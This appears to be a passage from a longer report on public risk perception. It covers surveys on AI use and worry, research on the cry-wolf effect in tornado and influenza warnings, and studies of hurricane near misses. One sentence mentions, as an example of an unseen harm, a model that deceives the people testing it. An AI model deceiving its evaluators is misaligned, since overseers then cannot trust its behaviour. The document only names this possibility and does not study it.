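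Gallup's study of 37 countries seems to support that conclusion. Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026 (Begeek, *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets*, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across the countries as a whole, but that people in Western countries were very worried. An average of 29% of people in seven rich Western countries used AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. The United States was the most worried country, where 74% of adults who knew about AI said it worried them. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

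Totals like these cannot show what use does to a person. Take two imaginary countries with Gallup's two rates of daily use:

| | Daily users | Share of them worried | Share of everyone else worried | Whole country worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 17% | 30% | 40% | 38% |
| Country B | 29% | 55% | 70% | 66% |

Country B has more daily users than the other country and far more worry, but in both countries daily users are less worried than everyone else. Country B's greater worry might come from its newspapers, job market or general mood. Singapore is a real exception to the paradox. It had the highest daily use in the study, at 46%, and 77% of people there who knew about AI thought it would help the country.

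Pew's trend has the same weakness. If using a chatbot slightly reassured people but two years of alarming news frightened them a lot, use and worry would still rise together.

### Who worries more within a country

Comparisons between people in the same country show the opposite pattern. In *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports Gallup's figures by how often people used AI.

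| Share worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Daily users worried least in both countries, though most still worried. Occasional users seemed slightly more worried than people who had never tried AI, but that may be chance. If each group had about 300 people, a gap of less than about seven points would be within a poll's normal margin of error.

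*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025, found a larger difference. After adjustment for age, sex, education and politics, people who used chatbots at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than everyone else on a 100-point scale from "more harms than benefits" to "more benefits than harms". Their odds of worrying about the risks were 0.35 times those of other people. For example, if 83% of the less regular users were worried (odds of 4.9 to 1), about 63% of regular users would be (1.7 to 1). These percentages are roughly consistent with the 70% who worried in the whole sample.

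The participants were unusually comfortable with technology. Enock and Margetts recruited them through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of people in Britain in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. The question also asked about the risks of "AI chatbots". A regular user could reasonably be relaxed about those and still fear what a much more powerful system might do.

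Gallup's American survey found a similar pattern. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% called it just another technological advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. The question didn't separate capability from harm, so the daily users may have been less impressed by AI, less frightened of it, or both.

This evidence fits poorly with the simple version of the experience explanation, which predicts that people who know AI better will take the warnings more seriously. It fits a version in which using AI without incident reassures people. Like the doctor with two hundred safe prescriptions, a chatbot user may have had thousands of conversations without trouble. Ordinary use would then lead people to expect less harm from AI, even while it led them to expect more capability.

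But worry about AI could also come first and keep people from using it. In the same American survey, 64% said they planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. If worried people avoid AI, daily users will be calmer than non-users even if using it changes nobody's mind. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the 37-country study, called this the biggest unanswered question in an interview with Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. A single survey, however large, cannot show which comes first.

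These surveys also sort people by how often they use AI, but the experience explanation depends on what they use it for and how good the model is. A student who asks a free chatbot for recipes every evening and an engineer who supervises a team of agents are both daily users. While designing its global survey, Gallup found that even people who used AI once a day felt very differently about it from people who used it several times a day. Surveys could easily improve by asking respondents whether they pay for AI, and for which product.

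### Use teaches people about some harms and not others

Heavy users of AI are more worried than lighter users about some of its effects. Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six products containing AI in the past week were more negative than lighter users about its effect on misinformation, though more positive about its use in medicine. A University of South Carolina survey report found that familiarity with AI can raise concern as well as reduce it, because people in knowledge and creative jobs were especially alert to losing work to AI.

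In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using a chatbot, 39% said they were growing too dependent on it, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) examined which failures people recognise. They gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot, each based on a real AI failure. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks the chatbot for safe recipes. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, in how developers collected data or decided what to release.

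The flood-plain residents Kates studied planned for the floods they remembered, and chatbot users may likewise expect the harms they have experienced. People can encounter made-up facts, fake pictures and laziness in ordinary use, but not an attack on a power grid or a model that deceives the people testing it. If this is right, more everyday use would make people better judges of small, frequent harms, while their views of catastrophe would depend on something else. None of these studies tested that directly.

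### Trying to change people's minds

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by changing what people see or hear and measuring their views before and after. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

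The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

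Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The study is weak evidence about the public. Its participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they arrived with a median estimate of 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk.

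Still, to the extent that the audience changed its mind, it did so just by hearing an argument, without using a better model. This is weak evidence against the idea that people cannot take the warnings seriously until they have seen the best AI for themselves.

Written arguments have had less orderly effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports changes in probability that were often hard to explain. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate of doom from 26% to zero. Many people may have no stable number to report. The critic of the forecasting panel cited a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median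 was 1 in 15 million. The change of wording shifted the median by a factor of 750,000, so the six-point rise at Harvard seems small by comparison.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) instead changed the experience of using a chatbot, by testing prompts that appeared during people's own conversations to make them aware of risks. Participants came to see the answers as less consistently correct, and 27 of 45 said afterwards that they were more cautious or less trusting even when the prompts were off. Their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. So people can learn that a particular answer is doubtful without revising their opinion of the technology, which suggests that what they learn from everyday use may affect their view of AI in general less than the experience explanation implies.

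### An experiment that would settle it

The experience explanation is most plausible as an account of why the public expects slow progress and seldom revises that view, although exponential growth bias explains the forecasts at least as well. In its original form, it does poorly at explaining why people are not more worried, because the people who use AI most worry least. The surveys are consistent with a version in which using AI without harm reassures people, but they are also consistent with worried people avoiding AI.

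A randomised trial could separate these. Researchers would recruit people who use only free AI tools or none, and assign them to five groups. Four groups would use an AI system for a month, two with a typical free model and two with the best agent available. In each pair, one group would use it for everyday questions and the other, with help, for the hardest tasks in their own work. The fifth group would get no system.

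If Shumer is right, everyone with the stronger model should come to expect more of AI. If Karpathy is right, expectations should change a lot only among people who also gave it hard tasks. If uneventful use reassures people, worry should fall in all four groups with a model, compared with the group that got none. If calm people choose to use AI more, the month should make little difference to anyone's worry.

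Participants should not know which model they have, because being told it is the best AI in the world may itself impress them. The researchers should also count everyone they assigned to a group, including those who gave up after two days. If they left out the dropouts, they would lose many of the people who disliked the tool, and it would seem to have changed more minds than it did.

At the end, everyone would read the same specific warning, such as the one about criminals using AI to shut down hospitals, and rate separately how much they believed its claims about current models, the trend and the harm. They would also predict a result that would be measured within a year, so the researchers could check whether experience had made them more accurate or only more excited.

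Adding a group that reads frightening articles about AI would be sensible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included one, called "Doomsday", to check whether people's answers could shift in one sitting. If even those articles had no effect, finding no effect from a month of using a better model would be very weak evidence that using it doesn't change people's answers.

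The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of worried people from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. A fall from 70% to 63% would take about 700 in each group, or 4,200 in all six. That is fewer people than Pew interviewed to find out what Americans think of when they hear the word "AI", though Pew did not have to give any of them a month with an agent.

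## Do false alarms weaken the response to later warnings?

Jones's charge that technology leaders cry wolf alludes to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears. If people behave like the boy's neighbours, each failed prediction about AI makes them less likely to heed the next warning, even if it is true. Researchers have studied this cry-wolf effect for about 40 years, mainly with American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Some studies found the effect and others did not, and a large recent experiment found a small one.

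Carnation, Washington, is a town of just over 2,000 people below a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's warning system set off the sirens by mistake, and a loudspeaker message told residents that the dam had failed. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that seven more false alarms followed within four years. Collienne Becker, who thought she was going to die in the first one, said that next time she would wait and try to check whether the alarm was real. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. But the director of the senior centre said the alarms had left her organisation better prepared. People in Hawaii were similarly divided after the false missile alert of January 2018. At least one told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be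 better prepared next time.

### Evidence that false alarms do harm

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984), studied this effect in the laboratory by threatening volunteers with painful electric shocks and then cancelling the shocks. Nautilus reports that each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, because people at home can look at the sky or ring a neighbour, whereas volunteers have little to judge a warning by except the experimenter's record.

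In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. Holding other factors constant, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how Simmons and Sutter defined the area and the period.

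These are large effects on an important outcome, but Simmons and Sutter had no record of how people responded to the warnings. They inferred that people in places with many false alarms were slower to take shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues studied 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They telephoned households in the affected counties within about a month of each event, interviewed 804 people about what they had done, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings over three years that were false. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. When the ratio was 20 percentage points higher, the odds of acting were about a third lower. So if 60% of people acted in a county where half the warnings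 were false, about 50% would act where 70% were false.

Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview. More seriously, everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the 804 interviews provide at most 17 ratios to compare. Anything else that differs between those counties, such as how many houses have a basement, could produce the same pattern.

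It is also unclear how the false alarm ratio could have affected people who did not know it. When respondents rated how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half the warnings in most of the areas were false. Their ratings did not match their county's ratio or predict whether they acted. People may get into the habit of ignoring sirens without counting false alarms, but nobody has shown that they do.

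### Evidence for little or no effect

In the summer of 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave for Hurricane Bertha and, about eight weeks later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf: Repeat Responses to Hurricane Evacuation Orders*, surveyed residents afterwards and found that the earlier false alarm had no significant effect on their decisions about leaving. The study covers real evacuations, which take a household far more time and money than sheltering in a basement for a few minutes, but only two alarms, compared with eight in Carnation.

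In the largest survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto questioned 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states during July and August 2016 and matched their answers to official records. On average, about 87% of the tornado warnings in a participant's county had been false alarms. Participants put the figure at 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual figures. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether participants said they had acted on a tornado warning.

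The first pair of surveys is consistent with anything from 3% lower to 15% higher odds of acting for each 10-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues estimated 18% lower odds for the same increase, which is well outside that range. The two teams' results therefore conflict, and imprecise estimates in the first surveys do not explain the difference.

Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, which they called puzzling. One possible reason is that people who act on warnings are more likely to notice the false ones. Someone who goes down to the basement for every warning may remember more false alarms than a neighbour who sleeps through them.

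Participants described mixed reactions to a false alarm. Fifty-eight percent agreed that it made them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, 44% that it made them more critical of later warnings, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding what to do. A person could reasonably agree with all three. When a warning turned out to be false, their strongest feelings were relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself.

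### Why the studies disagree

| Study | False alarms measured by | Response measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio for the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio for the county | Actions reported within weeks | Less action where the ratio is higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | People's own impression | Actions reported within weeks | No clear link |
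| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio for the county | Actions people remembered | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | People's own impression | Actions people remembered | Slightly more action among those who report more false alarms |
| Dow and Cutter | A recent unneeded evacuation | Decisions about evacuating | No significant effect |

Official false alarm ratios and people's impressions of them are nearly unrelated, so a study of one cannot confirm or refute a study of the other. An official ratio also describes a place rather than a resident's own experience. It counts warnings that a resident slept through and warnings for the far end of the county, and it is the same for someone who moved there last month.

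The studies also measure response differently. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent warning, while Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes and counted actions as small as collecting supplies. Other surveys have asked what people would do in a hypothetical tornado. Trainor and colleagues cite one by Ripberger and colleagues, which linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intended response. People may respond to a real warning more readily than they say they would.

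Despite this disagreement, neither side gives forecasters much reason to withhold warnings. Lim and colleagues advised forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. Simmons and Sutter believed that false alarms do harm, but found that the harm was about equal to the benefit of earlier warnings, so trading earlier warnings for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, would not have saved lives.

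### What experiments have added

Observational studies cannot separate the effect of false alarms from everything else about the places where they happen. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) avoided this problem by assigning false alarms at random. In the experiment, 2,000 people in Britain played a game of ten "seasons". Each season, players had 500 points, worth £5, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and said how many points they would pay for protection. Unprotected players lost all their points if the season was extreme. One group saw accurate forecasts, another saw forecasts that often overstated the risk, and a third saw forecasts that often understated it.

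By the end of the ninth season, 48% of the seasons in the overstated group had been false alarms, compared with 13% in the accurate group. Every group then got an accurate forecast for the tenth season. Among players who received a warning, those whose earlier forecasts had been accurate offered an average of 330 points for protection, and those with a history of false alarms offered 305. The cry-wolf effect was real but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation.

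The cut in players' offers was also much smaller than the false alarms could have justified. With accurate forecasts, a warning meant about a 73% chance that the season would be extreme. With overstated forecasts, it meant about 43%. Players who knew this and cared only about their average winnings would have cut their offers from about 360 points to about 220. The actual cut was 25 points, so the players did not come to ignore warnings as the villagers in the fable did. They had only nine seasons to learn from, which may partly explain why the cut was so small.

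Missed events had the opposite effect. In the tenth season, players whose forecasts had often failed to warn them offered more for protection than the accurate group, both with a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points, compared with 170).

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what an experiment found. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students at the University of Washington respond to winter weather forecasts. PreventionWeb called the result the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite it that way. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how many people complied. Both descriptions can be accurate if only large differences in the rate affect compliance.

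False alarms may weaken the response to later warnings most where people have experienced few or no real disasters. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, built a simple computer model of a community with a flood warning system. In the model, the cry-wolf effect mattered most where strong defences kept floods rare. This is plausible, since people in a town that floods every few years regularly see warnings come true. But this is a simulation, and the modellers built in the residents' loss of trust as an assumption.

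### Close calls

In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues argued that sorting every warning into right or wrong is too crude, and added a third category, the close call, for warnings that were nearly right. A tornado might touch down a mile outside the warned area, or a storm might weaken just before it reached the town. Official statistics count both as false alarms, but a resident who saw the funnel cloud is unlikely to think the forecaster made a mistake.

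People seem to make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, including a few who said forecasters had lied. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

Sauter and Wapler (2026), in *Which forecast errors matter most?*, asked visitors to two open days at the German weather service to grade hypothetical forecasts that had gone wrong, from 1 for excellent to 6 for insufficient. Forecasts that made people cancel their plans unnecessarily got an average grade of 3.36, and forecasts that failed to warn them got 3.85. The best grade, 3.17, went to a forecast of bad weather that struck somewhere else. Visitors to a weather service may be more forgiving than most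 people, and none of the examples involved a threat to life.

Close calls could explain why the people Lim and colleagues surveyed thought their warnings were much more accurate than the record shows. Suppose that of 100 warnings, 13 are right, 48 are close calls and 39 are plain mistakes. The official false alarm ratio is 87%, but a resident who doesn't count close calls as false alarms will put it at 39%. This split is invented to match the official and perceived averages, and only a survey that asked people about particular warnings could show whether they count this way. Close calls may also help explain Dow and Cutter's result, because the hurricanes that missed South Carolina did serious damage in the next state.

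### When it pays to heed a warner who is usually wrong

A high false alarm ratio does not make a warning useless. Suppose a dangerous event has a 2% chance of happening in any given week. The warning system catches 90% of these events, but it also sounds in 5% of the quiet weeks. The chance of a correct warning in any week is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The share of warnings that are false is therefore

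0.049 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 73%

This is close to the real figure for American tornado warnings. Suppose that protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20. Under the cost-loss rule, a person should act whenever the chance of the event is above 1/20, or 5%, and after a warning it is 27%. Someone who obeys 100 warnings spends 100 and avoids losses of about 540, even though about 73 of the warnings were false alarms.

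False alarms should still reduce trust if the listener is unsure whether the warner knows anything. Suppose a listener starts out 80% sure that the system works as described, and thinks that otherwise it sounds at random, so that a warning means only the usual 2% risk. A false alarm has a 73% chance if the system works and a 98% chance if it is random. After *n* false alarms in a row, the odds that the system works are

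4 × (0.731 / 0.98)ⁿ

| False alarms in a row | Belief that the system works | Chance of the event at the next warning | Act if protection costs 1? | Act if it costs 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 22% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 69% | 19% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 48% | 14% | Yes | No |
| 11 | 14% | 5.4% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 11% | 4.7% | No | No |

If protection is cheap, a listener who starts out fairly confident that a warning system works should still act on the sixth warning after five false alarms, despite now doubting the system. Ignoring the next warning is justified only after twelve false alarms in a row, a run that a working system would produce only about 2% of the time. If protection costs four times as much, the listener should stop responding after two false alarms.

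The evidence may justify losing some trust after false alarms, and that loss may not change what a sensible person does. A finding that false alarms lower trust therefore does not by itself show that people discount warnings. The example also suggests that the cry-wolf effect should be stronger for actions that take more time and effort, such as driving inland for two days rather than going down to the basement, although Dow and Cutter found little effect even for evacuations.

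### Two influenza warnings

In February 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died from a strain of swine influenza that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The virus never spread beyond the base. Officials halted the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then investigators had linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, at a rate of roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

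The outcome does not prove that Ford's advisers were wrong to worry, because a pandemic warning can be worth acting on even if a pandemic is unlikely. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticised officials for deciding everything at once. Officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for signs of spread before giving it to anyone. Under the cost-loss rule, the evidence supported a cheap precaution like stockpiling much better than an expensive one like mass vaccination.

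Commentators seldom offer measurements from before and after the programme to support their common claim that it damaged Americans' trust in vaccination for years. Even a measured fall in trust would be hard to attribute to the false alarm, because the public had also seen the vaccine hurt people.

In June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, but the illness was mild for most people. A 2010 report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that scientists who advised the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to profit.

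A review committee chaired by the same Harvey Fineberg answered the charges in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the decisions. But it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic, and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity. The secrecy was a bad mistake because people who suspected the advisers had no way to check their suspicions.

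The WHO's 2009 warning of an H1N1 pandemic was not a false alarm by the usual definition, because there was a pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated the true number in the first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000. People who remember the warning as a false alarm are judging it against the catastrophe they expected.

There is some evidence of later distrust in France, where the government had ordered far more vaccine than people wanted. Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues (2013), in *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination*, compared national surveys and found that the share of adults unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The timing suggests that the pandemic contributed, but the French had also heard rumours about the vaccine's safety and complaints about the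 government's contracts with manufacturers. The surveys cannot show how much of the change came from a feeling that officials had raised a false alarm, and they did not test how people would respond to the next pandemic warning.

### What carries over to AI

None of these researchers tested warnings about AI. *Below the Surface*, a 2026 paper on trust in science, makes the related argument that repeated promises of imminent revolutions reduce public trust when the revolutions don't happen. But it doesn't test this claim, and it is about promises, not warnings. Everything that follows is therefore an inference from other hazards.

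On Pew's figures, Americans have become much more worried about AI during the years when the failed predictions accumulated. This is the best reason to doubt that the cry-wolf effect explains much about the response to AI warnings. The false alarms may have slowed the rise in worry, but they plainly did not stop it.

The tornado figures do not transfer to warnings about AI, because a tornado warning expires within the hour, whereas the gravest AI warnings are mostly undated or long-dated. People should therefore lose very little trust in those AI warnings while nothing happens. Someone who starts out thinking Hubinger's 10% and a chance of 0.1% equally likely to be right should, after a safe decade, still think his figure about 47% likely to be right, down from 50%, and a much larger drop would be discounting the warning.

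The number of sources matters as well. A tornado forecaster answers for one agency's record, but Jones put Bill Gates's prediction about spam on the same charge sheet as warnings from people who had nothing to do with it. If ten people each give one warning about AI, and each warning is 90% likely to be right, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A critic who treats everyone who issues warnings in a field as one person will usually find a false alarm, however careful most of them are. Researchers could easily test whether the public does this. They could show people a failed AI prediction, then a new warning from either the same person or someone else, and see whether the second person loses credibility too.

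The model of Sawada and colleagues suggests that warnings of catastrophe have a further disadvantage. People forgive tornado forecasters partly because tornadoes do arrive, and the players in the British game became more cautious after events that nobody had warned them about. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so the public can judge only warnings that no catastrophe has followed. Accurate warnings about smaller harms, such as voice fraud, might help to make up for this if people remembered who had given them.

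Warners can limit the effect of a false alarm by explaining it. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie, of University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people usually respond as well as before if they understand why an alarm was false, and that a single false alarm has a different effect from repeated ones. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) reach a similar view in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, and recommend public reviews after every emergency, like those California requires. Both summaries are more reassuring than Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures. But explaining a mistake takes little effort, and Hinton's admission that he spoke too broadly about radiologists is the kind of explanation these writers have in mind.

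Eaves and colleagues also describe how a dispute over false alarms can become a dispute over the institution that issues the warnings. When a cyclone threatened New Zealand in April 2026, one mayor refused to join neighbouring councils in declaring an emergency and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. The researchers call the result "institutional trust fatigue", because people have tired of the institution rather than its warnings. Trump's description of AI risk as a hoax looks more like this than like the cry-wolf effect, since he attacked the motives of the people giving the warning and said little about their record.

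If false alarms do weaken the response to AI warnings, the worked example suggests that they will reduce support for expensive precautions more than for cheap ones. Backing up a hospital's records is cheap, so it remains sensible even for someone who has heard many false alarms and has little trust left. Halting the development of more powerful AI would be very expensive, so someone who weighs costs this way needs far more confidence in the warners before supporting it, and a few failed predictions could be enough to change their mind.

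## Do visible signs and near misses lead people to act?

Before Hurricane Melissa, some Jamaicans said they would believe in the storm when they saw it, and people who doubt the warnings about AI might say the same. Research on hurricanes suggests that visible signs help people decide to act. But people often misread the signs, and a near miss can leave them less careful.

### Which signs predict leaving

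*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of people facing real hurricanes with 11 studies of what people said they would do in a hypothetical one. People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, noticed storm conditions, saw other people leaving or expected severe harm to themselves. Living in a mobile home or a high-risk area also predicted leaving, while demographic traits mattered less.

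*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) contains an earlier version of the analysis, which drew on 35 studies of real hurricanes. It reports how strongly each factor correlated with evacuating, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What people heard, saw or expected | Studies of real hurricanes | Average correlation with leaving |
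|---|---|---|
| An official warning | 16 | 0.36 |
| Friends or neighbours leaving | 8 | 0.32 |
| Death or injury to themselves or their family | 6 | 0.22 |
| Businesses closing | 2 | 0.20 |
| Storm conditions | 2 | 0.17 |
| An intense hurricane | 8 | 0.07 |

Suppose half of all households saw their neighbours leaving and half left. A correlation of 0.32 would mean that 66% of those who saw neighbours leaving left themselves, compared with 34% of the others.

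Social cues predicted leaving about as well as official warnings did, while environmental cues, such as storm conditions, predicted it less well. It is unclear whether social cues or official warnings matter more. Their margins of error overlap, and in the studies that reported simple correlations, social cues had the stronger correlation with leaving, at 0.35 against 0.25. The figure for environmental cues is based on only 1,069 people. Correlations also do not show what caused people to leave. A family living on the beach is more likely than one inland to receive an evacuation order, see the neighbours packing and watch the waves rise, and the neighbours may be packing because they received the same order.

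The ranking was different in studies of imaginary hurricanes, where the storm's intensity had a correlation of 0.31 with people's stated plans and official warnings only 0.15. People seem to expect a storm's strength to persuade them, but when a real one comes, they respond more to orders and to each other. Only two of these studies measured intensity, so the contrast is tentative. Still, it is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask what would make someone act on a warning about AI.

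If social cues work the same way for AI, most of the ones people see are reassuring, such as colleagues who use chatbots and seem fine. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was about the closest equivalent to seeing a neighbour prepare to evacuate, but few people know an AI researcher personally.

### Misreading a storm at close range

Robert Meyer, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and his colleagues surveyed coastal residents as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. This avoided the usual problem of relying on people's memories of what they had believed.

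The residents knew Hurricane Sandy was coming, and they even overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would reach their homes. But they underestimated the damage such winds could do, and they thought the greatest threat was wind when it was water. Many prepared, but mostly for a short spell of moderate wind rather than a flood. Sandy's storm surge, the sea water that a hurricane pushes ashore, reached up to four metres, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses*. The National Hurricane Center later attributed 41 of the storm's 72 direct deaths in the United States to the surge.

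Meyer told Knowledge at Wharton that people remember past storms very well, so forgetfulness does not explain the poor preparation. *Decision science perspectives on hurricane vulnerability*, which adds surveys from Hurricanes Earl and Irene, lists poor mental models of storm risk among five obstacles to protection. Someone who thinks of a hurricane as a strong wind will watch the trees and may feel relieved when they stay up, even if flooding is still a threat.

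The mistake matters if people leave because they fear water. In *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, which covers the US Gulf Coast, people who thought they were at high risk from surge had about five times the odds of evacuating, compared with about 1.6 times for wind. If 30% of people who saw little risk would leave, so would about 68% of those who feared surge and 40% of those who feared wind. But in Huang's own survey of people who had faced Katrina or Rita, wind was the better predictor.

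The familiar hurricane categories, from 1 to 5, measure only wind. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* describes a scale that also reflects other hazards. A pilot study of 401 people gave initial support to the idea that this scale helps people identify a storm's main danger and makes them more willing to evacuate.

People can misread signs of AI in the same way. For many Americans, the most visible sign of AI is a data centre. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centres in July 2026, though opponents surveyed by Quinnipiac mostly gave practical reasons such as electricity costs. People can live beside a data centre and strongly dislike it without learning anything from it about what its models can do.

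### When a near miss reassures people

When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, residents could conclude that their town is in danger or that it is safe. In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon calls these "vulnerable" and "resilient" near misses. The same storm can be either, depending on whether people think of it as a disaster that almost happened or as one that did not happen.

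Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, ran experiments on flood insurance and evacuation. Some participants read about a near miss, in which they had escaped an earlier hazard by luck. They bought less insurance than the other participants, with some buying none, and were less willing to evacuate. Newswise reports that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same choices as the general public.

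Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told participants about a hurricane threat and varied what they read about earlier storms. One group read that an earlier storm had passed without harm, another read about a near miss that included some obvious harm, and a third read nothing about earlier storms. The group that read about the harmless near miss was the least likely to take protective measures. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found the same pattern in decisions about whether to evacuate, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or continue drilling for oil in deep water.

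Describing an event as nearly a disaster leads people to protect themselves more than describing it as a safe escape does. The effect is much smaller compared with saying nothing, because the description mainly restores the caution people would have had anyway. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a close call with AI will make the public more cautious.

The reason a harmless near miss reassures people is less certain. Dillon thinks the near miss changes how bad they expect the next event to be, not how likely they think it is. In the 2015 experiments, a harmless near miss made participants more optimistic in general without changing their willingness to take risks, and this optimism accounted for their weaker precautions.

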